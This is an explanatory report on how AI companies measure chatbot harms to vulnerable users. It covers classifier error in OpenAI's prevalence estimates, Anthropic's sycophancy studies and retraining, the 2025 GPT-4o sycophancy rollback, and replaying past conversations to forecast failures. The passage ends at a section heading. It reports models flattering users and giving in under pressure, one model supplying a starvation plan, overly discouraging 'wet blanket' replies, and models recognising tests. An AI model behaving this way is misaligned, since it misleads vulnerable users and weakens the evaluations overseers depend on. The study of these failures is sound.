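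These figures also describe the users' state, not how ChatGPT replied. In NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), Laura Reiley says that her daughter, Sophie Rottenberg, died by suicide in February 2025, and that Sophie's best friend later found months of her exchanges with the chatbot on her laptop. The exchanges fill nearly 1,800 pages. A weekly estimate would have counted Sophie as one person at most, whether ChatGPT's replies over those months got safer, worse or stayed the same.

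### When false flags outnumber real cases

OpenAI warned that its estimates may change substantially, and that small differences in method have large effects on them. In a footnote, it compared the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI reported the same rate, one in 10,000, for messages with signs of psychosis or mania.

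Suppose a classifier reads a million messages, of which 100 (0.01%) show real signs of psychosis. Its recall is 90%, so it flags 90 of them. Its false-positive rate is 0.1%, meaning it wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless messages, or about 1,000. Only 90 of its 1,090 flags are real, a precision of about 8%. A company that published the raw share of flagged messages would report 0.109%, almost eleven times the true rate.

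If the company knows its classifier's error rates, it can correct the figure. Call the true prevalence p, the recall r and the false-positive rate f. The observed share of flagged messages, q, is made up of real cases that the classifier caught and harmless messages that it flagged by mistake:

q = r × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (r − f)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. In the example, q is 0.10899% before rounding, so p = (0.10899% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%) = 0.01%, which matches the true rate.

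The correction works only if f, the false-positive rate, is known very precisely. If the company believes f is 0.1% but it is really 0.11%, the classifier flags about 1,190 messages and the formula gives a prevalence of 0.021%, about twice the true value. If f is really 0.09%, the formula gives a negative prevalence. Measuring a false-positive rate of 0.1% to within 0.01 percentage points would require running the classifier on about 400,000 messages known to be harmless.

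Checking the flagged messages takes much less work. If clinicians read 500 of the 1,090 and found that about 8% were real, the company could multiply the observed rate by that precision and divide by the recall. This would put the prevalence between about 0.007% and 0.013%, allowing for chance in the sample. But the flagged messages are the most private ones in the data, and a rule against human review, like the one Phang and colleagues followed, would forbid clinicians from reading them. The recall would also remain uncertain, because the ten missed cases are spread among nearly a million unflagged messages, and a person reading at random would find one in about every 100,000.

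A second, stricter classifier could remove many false flags without anyone reading the conversations. If it kept 90% of the real cases and only 1% of the false ones, the 1,090 flags would shrink to 81 real and 10 false, a precision of 89%. That assumes the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes. If both run on similar language models, both may wrongly flag a novelist's account of a breakdown.

If OpenAI's 0.01% figure is the raw share of messages flagged for psychosis or mania, the classifier's false-positive rate can't be much above 0.01%, a tenth of the rate in the example, because the false flags are part of that share. The false-positive rate could have been higher if OpenAI corrected the figure or rechecked the flags, but it didn't say whether it did either. The true share of such messages could also be lower or higher than the published one. If half the flags were wrong and the classifier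 caught 90% of real cases, a raw 0.01% would mean a true share of about 0.006%. If every flag was right but the classifier caught only half the real cases, the true share would be 0.02%. The estimates are still good evidence that there are hundreds of thousands or millions of these conversations a week, but they can't be used to compare, say, 0.07% one year with 0.05% the next unless OpenAI keeps its method fixed. OpenAI says future measurements may not be comparable.

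### Why long users look riskier

False flags also build up with length. If a harmless message has a chance f of being wrongly flagged, it has a chance 1 − f of passing. If errors on different messages are independent, all n messages in a harmless conversation pass with probability (1 − f)^n, so the chance of at least one false flag is

1 − (1 − f)^n

With f = 0.1%, it grows like this:

| Harmless messages | Chance of at least one false flag |
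|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 50 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 500 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

A study that counts a conversation as risky when any message in it is flagged would therefore find 500-message conversations about 40 times as risky as 10-message ones, even if nothing went wrong in any of them. Someone who sends 500 messages a week would likewise look far more troubled than someone who sends ten, and a company could mistake its classifier's errors for evidence that heavy use harms people.

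Even a much better classifier, with a false-positive rate of 0.01% per message, would give a user who sends 25 messages a week a 0.25% chance of at least one false flag, which is higher than any of OpenAI's three shares of users. If OpenAI's average user sends that many messages and one flag is enough to count a user, its 0.07% estimate for psychosis or mania would require a false-positive rate below about 1 in 36,000. OpenAI's system may be that accurate, or it may apply a stricter rule to users than to messages.

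Phang and colleagues noticed the problem in their own method. Their classifiers can rate each message separately and count the conversation as flagged if any message is. In the production data they had the model rate each whole conversation in one go, so the table above doesn't apply directly, though a longer transcript still gives a model more to misread. In the randomised trial, they tried a correction. For a conversation with N rated messages, of which m were flagged, they calculated the chance that a random selection of K messages would include at least one flagged one:

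1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Conversations with fewer than K messages are still scored yes or no. With K = 20, a 500-message conversation scores 4% if it has one flag and about 88% if it has 50. If all the flags are false and occur at the rate f, the average score is 1 − (1 − f)^20, or about 2%, and it no longer rises with length beyond 20 messages.

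With this correction, heavier users in the trial still triggered the classifiers more often, but the heaviest scored relatively lower than before. This is fairly good evidence that the link between heavy use and emotional cues is real but that errors or conversation length had exaggerated it. The team reported the uncorrected scores elsewhere because they are easier to interpret.

The correction works for cues that recur, like pet names, but it hides single serious events. The starvation plan is one dangerous reply in a conversation of 120 turns. If a classifier rated all 120 replies and correctly flagged only that one, the conversation would score 17%, while a 15-turn chat with one false flag would score 100%. Requiring two flags before counting a conversation also hides single events, and false positives still become more likely as conversations get longer, though more slowly. Over 500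 harmless messages, the chance of two or more false flags is still 9%.

Comparing equal numbers of early and late replies avoids this problem. The classifier has as many chances to err in the first 50 replies of a long conversation as in the last 50, so a higher share of flags at the end can't come from length alone.

The increase could still come from the classifier making more errors late in a long transcript. Giving it the same amount of earlier text for each message would remove that difference, but then it couldn't use turn 8 to judge turn 108, and the starvation plan might look like an ordinary request for recipes. An analyst could instead keep the full transcript and run the classifier on long conversations known to be harmless. If flags increase there at the same rate, the original increase is error. Programming sessions would be the easiest to collect, but a classifier for suicidal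 thoughts probably makes fewer errors on code than on harmless conversations about grief, and someone has to read those to know that they are harmless.

### How much better the replies became

In its October post, OpenAI also estimated how much less often ChatGPT's replies fell short of the company's guides after it updated the default model on 3 October. It compared the updated model with the 15 August version, both in production traffic and on more than 1,000 deliberately hard conversations for each area. Clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model.

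| Area | Fall in undesired replies, production | Replies that met the guides on hard tests, August and October | Fall in undesired replies, clinicians' ratings against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related | 65% | 27% and 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% and 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 50% and 97% | 42% |

The hard tests are meant to produce much worse scores than average use would. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, explains that the company built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and that their error rates don't represent average traffic. The 27% score therefore doesn't mean that ChatGPT mishandled three quarters of conversations about delusions in August.

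The improvement on such tests is also likely to be larger than the improvement in ordinary use. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 sensitive conversations are as hard as the test, and that an update cuts failures in those from 73 to 8. In the other 900, the chatbot fails in 18 (2%) both before and after the update. Total failures drop from 91 to 26, or by 71%, compared with 89% on the test. The failure rate after the update is 2.6% across all 1,000 conversations and 8% on the test. Building the test from one model's mistakes widens the gap, because almost any other model will make some of its mistakes on different conversations and so look better on the test.

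The measured improvement depends on the test, even within one subject. The table's scores for suicide and self-harm imply that failures fell by 61%. The addendum compares the same two versions of the model on two separate tests. Failures fell by 47% on the test for users who express an intent to harm themselves and by 44% on the test for users who ask for instructions.

The production figures, by contrast, come from real use, but OpenAI gave only the fall and not the starting rate. A 65% fall could take undesired replies from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. If 1.2 million people a week each received one reply at a moment of suicidal risk, 42,000 of them would get an undesired reply at a rate of 3.5%, and 4,200 at 0.35%. "Undesired" covers any reply that doesn't fully follow the guides, so it may include minor lapses as well as dangerous advice. For self-harm, OpenAI attributes the fall to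 extra safeguards as well as the new model. By then, OpenAI had begun to send the new model sensitive conversations that started with other models.

Grading errors could make OpenAI's measured improvement smaller or larger than the true one. If undesired replies fell from 10% to 2%, an 80% reduction, a grader that caught 90% of them but also flagged 2% of good replies would measure a fall from 10.8% to 3.8%, or 65%. False flags make an improvement look smaller when they occur at the same rate before and after. Grading errors could also exaggerate an improvement if the new model's replies use phrases that the grader treats as signs of a good reply, such as a hotline number, without being safer in other respects.

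Clinicians' judgments aren't a firm standard either. When more than one clinician rated the same reply as desirable or undesirable, they agreed 71–77% of the time. Two people who each called 70% of replies desirable at random would agree 58% of the time, so the clinicians' agreement is above chance but not by a wide margin. OpenAI describes it as fair. A score of 97% from an automated grader therefore means that the model follows one written interpretation of good practice, which a competent psychiatrist might dispute in some cases. The disagreement matters less for the comparison with GPT-4o, because random differences between raters would obscure a gap between two models rather than create one. OpenAI didn't say whether the clinicians knew which model had written each reply.

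### The long-conversation test

Only one of the October results directly concerns conversation length. OpenAI built a new set of difficult long conversations in which users asked for instructions for suicide or self-harm. It based them on real situations and chose ones where models were likely to fail. OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable. Its chart compares how well different models' safety held up as the conversations went on, and the October version did best.

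This is the right kind of measurement for the weakness OpenAI admitted in August, but the result is hard to use. OpenAI didn't publish the number of conversations, and it's unclear from its description whether the 95% applies to replies or to whole conversations. If it applies to replies and failures are independent, a conversation with 20 such requests has only a 36% chance of containing no failure. The test also covers a request that any safety classifier would look for, but not a chatbot slowly coming to agree with a user's delusion, which was the main pattern in Anthropic's severe cases.

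A later result suggests that the 95% figure depends as much on the test as on the model. In May 2026, OpenAI reported a 50% gain on its newer test of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, which implies a starting score of two thirds or less. That test concentrated on cases where an early warning sign changes the meaning of a later request.

### What 2026 has added

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week and announced tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. Neither it nor the May post gave new prevalence figures. The May post did give some indication of how accurately a model can describe a user's earlier conversations. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the "safety summaries" that carry warning signs into later chats scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for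 factual accuracy. Some summaries therefore contain mistakes, which can affect how ChatGPT responds to someone in several conversations.

Without new estimates, people still use the old ones. In August 2026, NPR applied the 0.15% rate from October 2025 to 900 million users and estimated that more than 1.35 million people a week express suicidal plans or intent. This assumes that the rate stayed the same while the audience grew by 100 million and OpenAI replaced the model. When the original figures came out, Platformer hoped for updated data within six months to a year, to show whether changes to the model had made the problems less common.

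Steven Adler, who led safety work at OpenAI until late 2024, had given a reason to expect gaps like this. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes his warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them. The October post is partly evidence against that, since a company seeking only good publicity would be unlikely to announce that over a million of its users a week show signs of suicidal planning. But OpenAI announced this alongside falls of 65–80%, and its later posts have reported improvements without the prevalence.

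In October 2026, OpenAI published its first report on how teenagers use ChatGPT. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, the average is under 15 minutes a day, and fewer than 2% of teenagers use it for more than three hours without stopping. The average gives little reassurance because emotional use is concentrated among the heaviest users. The 2% figure is more useful, and the safety question is how ChatGPT behaves in the third hour of those sessions. OpenAI also said that in nearly half of the teenagers' conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared, the user took one or ended the chat within five minutes. We can't infer that the reminder caused this without knowing how many would have stopped anyway.

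The same week, an outside test checked whether OpenAI's systems notice a teenager in crisis. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers from the non-profit Common Sense Media discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's. No parent received an alert. This small test could measure recall without private data because the testers wrote the messages and knew that every account should have triggered an alert. With zero alerts from about a dozen accounts, the true alert rate could still be as high as roughly 20%. The test doesn't measure how many alerts are false.

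OpenAI disputes the result, saying that alerts can take hours to activate after accounts are linked and that much of the testing may have finished before then. Common Sense Media told The Indian Express that some accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alert. Notifications arrived only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. If the system does wait for weeks of such conversations, the delay may be meant to prevent false flags from single messages, but a parent would then learn of a child's crisis weeks after it began.

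## Anthropic's studies of personal advice, and the training that followed

OpenAI's prevalence estimates describe the state of ChatGPT's users. Anthropic's two published studies of people who turn to Claude for support or advice also looked at how Claude replied. When it published the second, in April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had trained its newest models to correct the weakness it had found, and that sycophancy in relationship advice had halved. The finding of a weakness deserves more trust than the reported halving, which was measured on a test built from earlier models' failures.

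### Emotional support in 2025

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) used a random sample of about 4.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 6 to 18 April 2025. A small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, excluded requests to produce content, such as blog posts or stories, then identified conversations in which people came for emotional or psychological reasons, including relationship advice, coaching, counselling and company. It found 131,484, or 2.9% of the sample.

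Claude pushed back in fewer than 10% of the supportive conversations, usually for safety reasons, such as when someone wanted dangerous weight-loss advice. To check the classifier behind that figure, three people labelled 100 conversations that users had chosen to share. The classifier's answers matched theirs 89.8% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025). That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a classifier that always answered "no" would have matched about 90% of the time if Claude pushed back in a tenth of those 100 conversations too.

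A low rate of pushback is also ambiguous, because users may rarely have needed contradicting or Claude may have been too agreeable. Anthropic itself raised the second possibility and worried that people might get used to unconditional support that human relationships rarely provide.

The researchers also asked whether conversations made people feel worse. In conversations with at least six user messages, they had Haiku rate the tone of the first three and the last three on a five-point scale from very negative (−1) to very positive (+1). On average the tone rose slightly, and the most common result was no change. Large swings in either direction were uncommon. Anthropic called the absence of clear negative spirals reassuring.

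This result can't show a lasting effect because the researchers did not follow anyone beyond a single conversation. They also measured the words people used, which may not match how they felt. People tend to describe a problem at the start and discuss it more neutrally later, as Anthropic notes, so the tone could become more positive even if the advice did nothing. The comparison also excluded anyone who gave up before a sixth message.

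The rating instructions are a more serious problem. Anthropic told Haiku to ignore the subject and judge only the emotion expressed, giving "I feel such peace thinking about death" as an example of a positive message. A suicidal person who grows calm late in a conversation could therefore count as an improvement. Sycophancy can also make the tone more positive, since a user who is told that a quarrel was all their partner's fault may well leave happier. In Anthropic's later study of disempowerment, users gave the worrying conversations above-average ratings.

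The researchers made two observations about long use but gave no rates for either. Longer counselling and coaching conversations sometimes turned into companionship, though the user had not come for that. In conversations with 50 or more user messages, people worked through trauma, conflicts at work and questions about AI consciousness. The researchers did not examine delusions, extreme use or emotional dependence.

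### From a million conversations to 38,000 requests for advice

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (April 2026) examined whether Claude agreed when it shouldn't have, which the pushback rate had left open. The researchers sampled a million Claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them so that each user counted once, which left about 639,000. A classifier then kept the conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives ("Should I…?" or "What do I do about…?") and dropped requests for facts or general opinions. This left 37,657 conversations, about 6% of the 639,000.

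Counting each user once stops a few heavy users from dominating the results. It also discards about 361,000 conversations from people who appeared in the sample more than once. Someone who asked Claude every night for a month whether to leave her husband would contribute one night's conversation at most. If Claude became a little more certain each night that she should leave, the study could not detect it.

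Health and wellness made up 27% of the requests, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. Most of the rest were about parenting, legal matters, ethics, spirituality and personal development.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether Claude was sycophantic in each conversation, based on whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly regardless of what the user wanted to hear. Typical failures included agreeing that a partner was "definitely gaslighting" the user after hearing only one side, and endorsing a plan to quit a job the next day with nothing lined up.

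Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. It chose to work on relationships because they produced the most sycophantic conversations in total. By its percentages, about 1,130 of about 4,500 relationship conversations were sycophantic, a third of all the sycophantic conversations in the study. The rate in the other subjects combined was about 7%.

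The gap between relationships and other subjects is easier to trust than the overall rate. As a made-up example, suppose Sonnet 4.5 caught 90% of the sycophantic conversations and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. The Rogan–Gladen correction would then cut the overall rate from 9% to 4.7%, but the relationship rate only from 25% to 23.5%. The comparison could still mislead if the grader made more mistakes in some subjects than in others. This is most likely for spirituality, where a grader could mistake respect for a user's beliefs for flattery.

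### Users who argue and users who explain

Users pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other subjects. (In the 2025 study, "pushback" meant Claude resisting the user.) Across all subjects, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those where the user didn't. Anthropic thinks it is harder for Claude to stay neutral under pressure because it is meant to be helpful and empathetic and has only the user's side of the story.

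The patterns that drew sycophantic replies included users criticising Claude's first assessment and users supplying a lot of one-sided detail. In an invented example that combines the two, a man asks whether his girlfriend, who hasn't answered his messages since an argument, is punishing him. Claude says she may need time. He answers that Claude doesn't know her, and over the next fifteen turns he describes a dozen other occasions when she went quiet. By turn 20 Claude agrees that her silence is a form of control.

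Both kinds of pressure grew during the conversation. The man could reject Claude's assessment only after Claude had given one, and he could then reject it again. He also kept adding to his account of her, and Claude never heard her side. A single-message test can include a long, one-sided story, but it can't include a user who refuses to accept the answer.

Some changes of mind are reasonable. If the twelfth detail were that the girlfriend had locked him out of the flat and taken his phone, Claude ought to revise its view. The classifier has to distinguish a justified change of mind from giving in to pressure, and it has no more information about her than Claude had.

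Users' pushback explains little of the extra sycophancy in relationship conversations, unless its effect there is much larger than elsewhere. Pushback was 6 percentage points more common in relationship conversations than in those on other subjects, and sycophancy was 9 points more common in conversations with pushback than in those without. Multiplying the two gives a difference in sycophancy of about half a point, but the observed difference was about 18 points. One-sided accounts are a more plausible cause, because a question about a relationship nearly always concerns someone who isn't there to answer.

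The doubling from 9% to 18% could be due to conversation length alone rather than pressure on Claude, because conversations with pushback are probably longer. If each reply had a 1% chance of being sycophantic, about 9% of conversations with nine replies would contain a sycophantic reply, as would about 18% of those with twenty. The classifier's criteria also make this result more likely, since Claude can only fail to hold its position when somebody challenges it.

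Anthropic did not break down sycophancy by conversation length in its post, or say whether Claude's sycophantic replies came before or after the user objected. Comparing Claude's replies immediately before and after an objection would test the explanation directly. Both examples in the post fit the explanation. In one, a user asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer back and forth after the user objected.

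### Turning the pattern into training data

Anthropic used these patterns to write synthetic scenarios about relationships. Claude wrote two replies to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well each reply followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how it wants Claude to behave. Training of this kind normally makes a model more likely to write replies like the one with the better grade. In the girlfriend scenario, that might be a reply that took the man's new details seriously but still declined to diagnose her motives.

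Privacy-preserving analysis suits this step. To write the scenario, researchers need to know that users often keep adding one-sided details after Claude disagrees with them, but not what any particular person said. Nobody's account of their marriage has to enter the training data. The method works less well for a failure that leaves no recognisable pattern in aggregated results, such as the starvation plan that contradicted a warning a hundred turns earlier.

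Synthetic scenarios also rely on simulated users, who tend to be more cooperative and less frustrated than real ones. Anthropic based its scenarios on patterns from real conversations, which helps, but a language model playing an angry husband may still give in sooner than a real husband would.

### Testing new models on old failures

To test whether the training had worked, Anthropic collected real conversations, shared by users through the feedback button, in which people had asked for guidance and earlier models had been sycophantic. It gave a new model part of each conversation as if that model had written Claude's side. This technique, called prefilling, makes the test harder because a model tends to stay consistent with what it appears to have said already. The classifier then graded the new model's next reply.

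Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, when giving relationship guidance. Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic released to only a few partners, was also sycophantic less often than earlier models. Both models also improved across the other subjects, although the new scenarios covered only relationships.

The examples show the improvement Anthropic wanted. Given the conversation about clingy texts, Opus 4.7 said the messages weren't clingy but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. It used the earlier turns, whereas Sonnet 4.6 had reacted to the latest objection. In another conversation, a user who wanted praise for their writing eventually asked Claude to estimate their intelligence from it. Sonnet 4.6 flattered them, but Mythos Preview said it didn't have enough information.

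Anthropic had used the same technique in its earlier post on users' well-being. When it gave newer models a broad set of old conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic, Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately only 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%. Yet all three had scored 70–85% lower than the older Opus 4.1 on sycophancy in simulated conversations. Opus 4.5 did better in real conversations about suicide and self-harm, responding appropriately 91% of the time.

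A model can therefore do very well with a simulated user and still struggle to abandon a bad position that it seems to have taken. Anthropic had not selected the old sycophancy conversations for failures, so some may have needed little correction, and the 10% figure isn't comparable with the April results. The result is still a reason to test models with both simulated users and old conversations.

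Prefilling measures whether a model can recover from mistakes already in the conversation. Anthropic noted that its earlier prefilled test on suicide and self-harm did not measure how likely Claude was to respond well from the start. The halving therefore does not mean that the rate in ordinary relationship conversations fell from 25% to 12.5%. A model that rarely gives in might seldom reach the point where the test begins, in which case users would gain more than the test result reflects. A model might also recover well from another model's mistakes but keep making its own.

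### How the choice of conversations can create an improvement

A chatbot's replies vary from run to run, so the same model would avoid some of the failures that Anthropic collected if it answered the same messages again. This is regression to the mean, in which results chosen because they were extreme tend to be less extreme the next time. Comparing a new model's answers with an old model's recorded failures would therefore overstate the new model's improvement. Anthropic compared Opus 4.7 with a rate for Opus 4.6, which suggests that both models answered afresh. This would remove the simplest version of the error.

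Like OpenAI's hard tests, a test built from one model's mistakes favours other models, even when the answers are fresh. Suppose two equally sycophantic models each fail in 100 of 1,000 conversations. Each model fails in its own 100 every time, but only 50 conversations make both models fail. A test built from the first model's failures would show it failing in all 100 conversations and the second model failing in only 50.

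| Conversations in the test | Old model fails | New model fails |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 100 (10%) |
| The 100 where the old model failed | 100 (100%) | 50 (50%) |

The new model is no better than the old one, but sycophancy appears to halve in the second test because that test leaves out the 50 conversations that only the new model gets wrong.

The size of this effect on the real result depends on which models wrote the conversations, and Anthropic says only that they came from "prior generations of models". The bias is probably small if Opus 4.6 wrote few of them, but selection could account for much of the halving if it wrote most. Anthropic could check by adding conversations that Opus 4.6 handled well and counting how often Opus 4.7 fails in those. The error bars on its chart cover only the chance variation from testing a limited number of conversations.

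The conversations also came from people who clicked a feedback button, and these people may differ from users who never do. As in any replay of old conversations, the user's later messages responded to the earlier model, so they can't show how the conversation would have continued after the new model's reply.

### Other explanations for the improvement

Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview differed from their predecessors in many ways besides the training on relationship scenarios, and Anthropic says it can't make causal claims about how much that training contributed. To isolate its effect, the company would have to train two versions of a model, one with the scenarios and one without, and test both.

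Sycophancy also fell in other subjects. Anthropic suggests that the relationship training generalised, but a broader change to the models could equally have reduced sycophancy everywhere, with the relationship scenarios adding little. A much steeper fall in relationship advice than elsewhere would be better evidence that the scenarios helped, though relationships also had more room to improve than most subjects.

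The conversations in the study date from March and April 2026, so the complete sample can't have guided the training of either Mythos Preview or Opus 4.7. An early version of Mythos Preview was in use inside Anthropic on 24 February, according to the company's *System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model on 7 April. Opus 4.7 became generally available on 16 April, according to *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, a summary on the technology website All Things How. Anthropic may have found the pattern in earlier data and repeated the analysis for publication, or added the scenarios late in training, but its post doesn't explain this. The sample could also include some of Opus 4.7's own conversations, which would make the 25% rate a poor baseline for judging that model.

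### Claude grading Claude

Claude models found the sycophancy, graded the training replies and graded the test, so a mistake they share would affect both the new model's behavior and its test score. If the graders scored replies too highly for opening with "I'm only hearing your side", the model could learn to open that way and still take the user's side.

Outsiders can also check little when the graders come from the company that trained the model. Anthropic's researchers adjusted the grading instructions and compared a small subset of the results with their own judgement, using feedback conversations that users had shared and allowed Anthropic's staff to read. They don't report in their post how often the two agreed. Independent clinicians or relationship counsellors could grade the same replies without being told which model wrote them.

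A sycophancy score measures only one kind of error, so a chatbot that contradicted everyone would score perfectly while giving bad advice. Anthropic attributed Haiku 4.5's better result on the earlier replay test to training that emphasised pushback, which testers sometimes found excessive. Anthropic had reduced the tendency to push back in Opus 4.5, which scored 10%.

The same tension appeared in a later model. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Sonnet 5 was also slightly more susceptible to prefilled text, the kind of pressure that the April test applied. A company that tracked only sycophancy would have missed the increase in wet blanket replies.

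### What happened to the people who asked

Some of the April conversations were high-stakes, including questions about medication doses, infant care, immigration and credit card debt. Anthropic found that Claude acknowledged its limits in these cases and recommended human help. But some users had said they were asking an AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional, so the recommendation may not have helped them much.

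About 22% of users mentioned another source of support, such as family, friends, professionals or websites. The transcripts don't show whom the others might have asked, or whether Claude changed anyone's mind. Anthropic proposes using its automated interviewing tool to follow up with people after they have received advice. Interviews would also help Anthropic study sycophancy, because a man who left his girlfriend on Claude's advice could say months later whether he had given Claude a fair account of her.

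Anthropic could test the halving on production traffic by running the April classifier on new relationship conversations with Opus 4.7 and comparing the rate with that for Opus 4.6. It would need to match the conversations for length and the users for how long they had used Claude. This test would include failures that the new model starts by itself, which the replay test leaves out. The same check isn't possible for Mythos Preview, because Anthropic gave it only to partner organisations for defensive cybersecurity work, and they don't ordinarily ask it for relationship advice.

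## Finding failures before release with the GPT-4o update and replayed conversations as examples

Anthropic can check a new model's relationship advice on production traffic only after releasing the model. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was overly agreeable. OpenAI has since developed a way to forecast a model's failures before release by replaying past conversations with it. The forecasts are useful for many failures that appear in a single reply, but they are less reliable for failures that emerge over long use, because a new model's replies change what users say next.

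### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI published two accounts of what happened, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* at the end of April and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) on 2 May. The dates come from the second.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release was complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concluded that the model was misbehaving and changed its system prompt late that night |
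| Monday 28 April | OpenAI began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours |

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, the scores used in training to make some replies more likely than others. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

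Before the release, offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared prompts, generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test also seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had not told them to look for sycophancy. Its release process had no test for sycophancy, and its safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI gave the A/B test more weight than the expert testers' concerns and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

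The update reached its first users about five days before the rollback was complete, and all users about four days before. The new system prompt reduced the problem after about three days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. According to OpenAI, the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI says it spent the weekend monitoring early use and internal signals, including user feedback. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) describes the public complaints, which came even though OpenAI hadn't announced the update and had expected it to be subtle. Three days is fast, but this failure was unusually easy to notice because it changed the tone of everyday replies. The woman who received a starvation plan at turn 108 would have had no reason to complain, and nobody else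 would have seen the plan.

In its first account, OpenAI wrote that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Sharma and colleagues later found that potentially disempowering conversations with Claude received above-average ratings, which fits this explanation.

OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Jain and colleagues' mixed results on memory make that plausible. But OpenAI didn't say how it had looked for one, and it had no test for sycophancy before the release, so it probably had little data on how memory affected sycophancy.

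### What production traffic could have shown sooner

The A/B test itself generated production traffic. OpenAI compared the two groups on thumbs ratings, which of two replies people preferred, and how much they used the product. These metrics mainly measure whether people like the model. OpenAI could also have run a classifier on the same conversations to rate the replies for sycophancy before the full release.

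It wouldn't have needed many conversations. Let p₁ be the share of sycophantic conversations with the old model and p₂ the share with the new one. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

If the update had doubled the share from 5% to 10%, about 430 conversations per group would have been enough to detect the change. Detecting a doubling from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 would have required about 235,000 per group, so a small trial could easily miss that a rare failure had become twice as common.

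The gradual release gave OpenAI another chance to catch the problem. On the Thursday, only some users had the update, so the same classifier could have compared the two groups' conversations within hours. But the classifier had to exist already, and OpenAI hadn't included sycophancy in its release checks. Open-ended clustering, which Anthropic has used to watch for surprises around product launches, can find problems that nobody has named in advance. It would still have missed the sycophancy if it grouped conversations by topic, since people were presumably asking about the same subjects as the week before.

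OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also planned an optional early trial for users who want to give feedback. Volunteers may notice sycophancy more readily than other users, but a trial that lasts a few days can't show what happens after months of use.

### How replaying past conversations works

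OpenAI's researchers wrote about "production evaluations" in December 2025 and published a fuller study in June 2026. Their method, deployment simulation, replays real past conversations with a new model to see how it would answer at the same point. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the method in five steps.

1. They draw user messages at random from recent ChatGPT traffic. For each one, they keep the conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
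2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. A language model with a fixed rubric for each known kind of misbehaviour labels the new replies. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same graders label real replies from the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

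If the graders flag 20 of 200,000 replayed replies for encouraging emotional dependence, the forecast is 10 per 100,000. Anthropic also tested Opus 4.7 on past conversations, but only ones in which earlier models had failed, so those tests couldn't produce this kind of forecast.

Software de-identifies the conversations before the replay by removing account identifiers and other identifying details. OpenAI still holds the individual transcripts, although it publishes only rates. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and Temporary Chats, a mode for conversations that people don't want kept in their history. If people tend to choose that mode for their most sensitive questions, the forecasts will underrepresent those questions.

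Replaying real conversations makes a test substantially more realistic than conventional evaluations and hard for a model to recognise. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% of real traffic it misclassified as tests. It correctly identified nearly all of the conventional evaluations as tests.

### How accurate the forecasts were

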